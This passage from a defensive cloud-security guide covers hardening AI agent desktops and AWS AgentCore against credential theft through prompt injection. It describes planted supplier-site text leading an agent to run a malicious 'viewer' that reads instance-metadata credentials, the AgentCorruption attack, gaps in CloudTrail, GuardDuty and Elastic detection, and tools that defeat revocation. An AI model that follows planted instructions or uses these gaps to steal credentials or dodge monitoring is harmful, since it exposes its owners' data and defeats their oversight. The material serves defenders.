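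1. Build the agent's software, its settings and the owner's public login key into the disk image, so that the desktop doesn't need a start-up script.
2. Launch the desktop with the metadata service off, and let only the people who maintain the desktops turn it on.
3. Send the desktop's web traffic through a proxy on another machine. The proxy admits the suppliers' sites and refuses private and link-local addresses.
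4. Restrict name lookups to the names that the desktop needs.

These controls all run outside the desktop, so the agent can have administrator rights there and install any software from approved sources. If planted text leads the agent to run the malicious "viewer", the program finds no metadata service and no role, and it can send anything else it finds to only a few destinations.

The main drawback for the company is extra maintenance. Every change to the agent's settings needs a new disk image. Systems Manager can't patch the desktops, so the company has to replace them with updated ones. CloudWatch's program won't work normally either, so the company needs another way to collect the desktops' logs.

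Someone also has to approve each new supplier's site, and websites often load parts of their pages from other addresses. METR's guide notes that a download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, needs two more host names on the list. Some pages will probably break for the price-comparing agent in its first weeks, and its owner will have to decide which missing addresses to allow.

If the company needs Amazon's management tools, it can leave the metadata service on for the host and run the agent in a microVM that the host blocks from reaching the endpoint. The agent can still be an administrator inside the microVM. The local firewall rule is the cheapest alternative, but the agent must use an ordinary account, and a person has to install any software that needs administrator rights.

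## Can stolen credentials be detected or made useless elsewhere?

An owner can often detect stolen credentials when a thief uses them from another computer, and on EC2 a policy can make them fail there. Both measures are much weaker if the attacker uses the credentials from the hijacked machine. Detection also tends to come late, because Amazon's audit log records what people do with credentials but not how they got them.

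### What the audit log leaves out

CloudTrail is Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services. If a thief uses a stolen role to list a company's buckets, CloudTrail records the call, the role, the time and the caller's address. It does not record the request to the metadata endpoint, because that request never left the machine.

CloudTrail can miss the use of the credentials too. It treats listing buckets as a management event and reading a stored file as a data event. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail does not record data events by default and that recording them costs extra. If the price-comparing company hasn't turned on this logging, a thief could copy every contract without leaving an entry in CloudTrail.

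The log entries that do exist identify the caller only by its role, so an investigator has to use the address, time and type of call to work out whether the agent or someone else made it.

### What can see the read itself

A monitoring program on the machine can detect which process contacts the metadata endpoint. Elastic's detection rule flags connections from command shells, scripting languages and download tools, and from any program in a temporary or home folder. The malicious "viewer" in the price-comparing example would probably match, because an agent would normally save a download in one of those folders.

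The rule also matches some legitimate software, such as start-up scripts and applications written in Python or Java. On a busy server, somebody has to check each alert against what the machine normally does. The alerts are more useful on an agent desktop with no role, where hardly any program needs to request credentials.

Elastic's rule exempts certain processes of the code editors Cursor and VS Code, so anyone who runs a coding agent in those editors should check what the exemptions cover. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to stop the monitoring program.

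Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, can link an event on a machine to later activity and report the sequence as one critical finding. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) gives the example of a suspicious process followed by cryptocurrency mining and attempts to keep access. How much GuardDuty can detect depends on which protection plans the owner has enabled.

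### Which AgentCore logs are off by default?

On AgentCore, the owner depends mostly on the platform's logs. According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail records by default when somebody creates an AgentCore component and gives it a role, but not when somebody runs a command in one or opens a session, because those are data events.

| Component | What the owner gets by default | What the owner has to turn on |
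|---|---|---|
| Runtime and harness | The text of commands that callers submit directly | Data events, which show who submitted them |
| Code interpreter | Usage figures | Data events, and application logs of the submitted code and its output |
| Browser | Usage figures | Data events, which show who opened or controlled a session |
| Memory | Usage figures | Logs and traces |

The table combines BeyondTrust's findings with AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. Data events include the caller's identity and address but not the command or code, so an owner also needs a log of the command or code to learn who ran what. The browser has no log of what happens during automation, so AWS could not see BeyondTrust steal credentials through it, even with every log turned on.

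The code interpreter's application logs can also expose credentials. When BeyondTrust used an interpreter to read a role's credentials, the log recorded the output, including the credentials. Anyone with access to that log could have used the credentials until they expired, so owners should restrict who can read these logs.

These logs also show little of what a program does after it starts. If a Runtime agent launched the "viewer" with its own shell tool, and the agent's application recorded its tool calls, the owner might see the launch but wouldn't see the metadata request made inside the program.

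### GuardDuty's alerts for stolen credentials

GuardDuty raises an alert when someone uses an EC2 instance's credentials from a computer outside AWS. Until January 2022, a thief could avoid this alert by using the credentials from another AWS customer's account. AWS then added a second alert for that case (AWS, 2022).

Amazon later added an alert for credentials stolen from Lambda, its service for running short programs, and used outside AWS. In July 2026, Amazon extended detection to credentials stolen from ECS containers and used either outside AWS or from another AWS account. Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, tested this update by taking credentials from a container on Fargate and using them outside AWS. GuardDuty detected the misuse even though the role had no permission for either of the calls he tried, so the alert doesn't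 depend on the thief's calls succeeding.

AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* shows several gaps:

- At most, the alerts cover use from outside AWS or from another account. They don't cover a thief who stays on the hijacked machine or moves to another one in the same account.
- The documentation names EC2, Lambda and ECS, but not AgentCore's execution roles.
- GuardDuty can raise these alerts from management events or from activity in storage buckets. The second source needs its S3 Protection plan, without which a thief who went straight to the contracts might not cause an alert.
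- If activity from one outside computer continues, GuardDuty starts to treat it as normal and stops raising the alert for that source. An owner who ignores the first alert may not get another.

False alarms happen when a company routes its cloud traffic through its own offices, because normal requests then seem to come from outside AWS. The company can suppress alerts for those offices' IP addresses, but it should keep the exception narrow.

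GuardDuty also has alerts that don't depend on where the credentials came from. One covers requests made through Tor to list resources. Capital One's logs contained such requests in March 2019.

AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes a protection plan that analyses data events from AgentCore and two other AI services to look for unusual use of models. It could help catch a thief who runs language models at the owner's expense. The owner has to enable it, and the console still labelled it a preview in July, according to Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026).

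### Elastic's rules for AgentCore

Elastic has published two rules that partly fill the gap for AgentCore. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes one that raises an alert when an execution role successfully calls an Amazon service it hasn't called before. An agent's role normally calls only a few services, so a new request to Amazon's permission system, for example, suggests that somebody has stolen the credentials and is exploring.

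Despite its name, the rule doesn't check where the call came from. A developer who connects an agent to a new database triggers the same alert as a thief. Elastic tells investigators to compare the caller's address with AgentCore's usual addresses. An address on an outside network is strong evidence of theft.

The rule also misses some serious attacks because it ignores calls to AgentCore and to Amazon's logging and container image services, which ordinary agents use all the time. AgentCorruption used those same services to find other agents, download their code and read their conversations. Detecting that attack requires an additional rule based on the caller's address. The standard rule also identifies roles by Amazon's usual naming patterns, so an owner who chose a different name has to add that name to the rule.

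The second rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, searches the prompts people send to an agent for the metadata address, its usual paths or the names of AWS keys. It also looks for common jailbreak phrases combined with a request for secrets. It raises an alert even if the model refuses, which gives the owner early warning of an attempt.

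Legitimate security tests set off this rule, and so can an engineer who asks an agent how the metadata service works. The rule checks only the prompt the caller submits, which is its main weakness. It might have caught the chat message in AgentCorruption, depending on the wording, but it would miss instructions planted on a supplier's website, because the agent reads those later, through a tool.

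### Credentials that work only from their own machine

An owner can also make stolen EC2 credentials fail elsewhere. Since March 2023, each set of credentials has included the private network (VPC) ID and main private address of the instance that received it, according to AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023). A policy can refuse requests that come from a different network or address. Before that, owners had to list the permitted networks and addresses in the policy themselves.

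Suppose the price-comparing company had kept a role on its desktop, and the "viewer" has just sent the role's credentials to an attacker. What happens next depends on the policy:

| Where the attacker uses the credentials | No condition | Must match the network | Must match the network and address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own computer | Works | Refused | Refused |
| Another machine on the desktop's private network | Works | Works | Refused |
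| The hijacked desktop | Works | Works | Works |

With either condition, Amazon's storage service refuses requests from the attacker's own computer, even though the credentials are genuine.

The last row shows the limit of this defence. A program on the desktop sends requests from the right network and address, so the policy accepts them. The attacker can also pass further requests through the desktop for as long as they control it. With the policy in place, though, the attacker needs the desktop the whole time, so shutting it down ends the access, and limits on outbound traffic still apply.

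AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* explains that requests must travel through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network and an Amazon service. This is unrelated to the metadata endpoint. A request over the public internet carries no private network ID, so the policy refuses it. If the company adds the condition before it sets up the connection, its own agent loses access to the contracts.

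The policy needs exceptions for some normal activity. In April 2023 AWS corrected its example policy, which had stopped instances from attaching encrypted disks. Owners may also need to exempt services that have no private connection or that act on the role's behalf. AWS warns against checking only the private address, since two unrelated networks can use the same one.

An owner can attach the condition to one bucket or apply it across many accounts with a service control policy, but it works only for credentials issued to EC2 instances. For AgentCore in VPC mode, an owner might be able to use the older method of naming the permitted network in the policy, but should test this first because the platform's own calls may take another route.

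If the company follows the safer design, with no role on the desktop, it should put the condition on the broker's role. The broker makes few kinds of call and runs on a machine whose owner controls its network. Credentials stolen from the broker through an SSRF flaw would then be useless on the attacker's own computer.

### Keys that never leave the hardware

A network condition restricts where someone can use a copied credential. Another approach is to prevent copying by keeping the key in secure hardware that won't release it. People already log in to websites this way with passkeys, but a person must approve each use.

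Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a version for agents. It would work roughly like this:

1. A separate program, outside the agent's control, creates a key in secure hardware for each service the agent will use.
2. A person signs a "mandate" that lists the services and actions allowed, and when the permission ends.
3. When the agent wants to act, the separate program checks the mandate and signs the request. The software that runs the agent, not the model, supplies the address of the service.
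4. For risky actions, such as publishing software, the person has to approve that specific action on their own device.
5. The service returns a short-lived access token that works only together with the hardware key.

If planted text sent the agent to an attacker's website, the agent would have no key for that site, and a stolen token would fail on another computer. But a hijacked agent could still misuse any service its mandate allows, for instance by reading the contracts in the price-comparing example.

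The proposal has other gaps. It doesn't protect a developer's computer from an attacker with administrator rights, and many desktop agents have those rights. The signing program is supposed to refuse software it didn't launch, but that check may not stop a malicious download that the agent started. For cloud services, the design relies on short-lived credentials, which a thief could probably still copy and use unless the provider also tied them to the key. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so nobody knows yet how well it would work in practice.

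### How to cancel temporary credentials

The owner of a stolen permanent key can delete it, but AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that temporary credentials remain valid until they expire and that nobody can revoke them. However, AWS checks their permissions every time someone uses them, so the owner can make them useless by changing the role's permissions.

AWS's console has a button that revokes a role's temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button adds a rule to the role that denies every action by credentials issued before a cut-off time. The cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future, so the rule also covers credentials issued while it is spreading through Amazon's systems. Credentials issued after the cut-off work normally.

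That last detail is why the owner has to deal with the machine first. Suppose the company discovers the theft at 10:25 and presses the button, but leaves the hijacked desktop running with its role. The attacker's copy stops working, but the metadata service later receives new credentials, the program on the desktop collects them, and the attacker has access again.

A safer order for an EC2 desktop would be:

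1. Isolate the desktop from the network, but keep it running if possible, because its memory may contain evidence.
2. Detach the role or turn off the metadata service. A security group doesn't block metadata requests, so an isolated machine can still collect new credentials, though it can't easily send them anywhere.
3. Revoke the credentials already issued.
4. Check everything the role has done since the first suspicious call, including any users, keys or roles it created.
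5. Replace any other passwords and keys that were on the machine, and look for altered agent memory.

The third step affects every machine that uses the role, so if 200 desktops share it, they all lose access until they get newer credentials. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes ways to refuse a single session instead, which is slower to set up but causes less disruption. It also warns that a bucket's own policy may give the role access. In that case, removing the permission from the role isn't enough, and the owner should add an explicit refusal for the bucket.

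### When revocation is too slow

AWS says that a policy change can take a few minutes to take full effect. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that policy changes typically take about two minutes, while changes to group membership may take hours. Deleted keys can also keep working for a while. The security company Aikido found this with Google's API keys, and the trade site PPC Land puts the delay at 23 minutes. That figure doesn't apply directly to a hijacked agent desktop, because Google's metadata service returns tokens rather than long-lived API keys.

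On AWS, an attacker who steals a powerful role can use the few seconds before a permission change fully takes effect to keep their access. The security company OFFENSAI released a test tool called notyet, which uses administrator-level credentials to undo an owner's attempts to remove them. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* reports an independent test in which its researcher tried deleting and editing the role's policy, adding new deny rules, revoking the session, deleting the role and running Amazon's automated containment procedures. Each time, the tool detected the change and reversed it, or switched to a new identity, before the change had fully taken effect.

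A service control policy stopped it, because even an account administrator can't remove a policy set for the whole organisation. Sonrai's own product also worked by using the same kind of policy. Scripts that rapidly repeated a containment step sometimes succeeded, but they might not work against a different tool.

The tool needs permission to change the account's permissions. A thief who could only read the contracts bucket couldn't do any of this, so ordinary revocation should work against them. For agents with broader roles, the owner should prepare an emergency service control policy before an attack and decide who may apply it. That requires AWS Organizations, Amazon's system for managing several accounts together. The agents must also run outside the organisation's management account, because these policies have no effect inside it.
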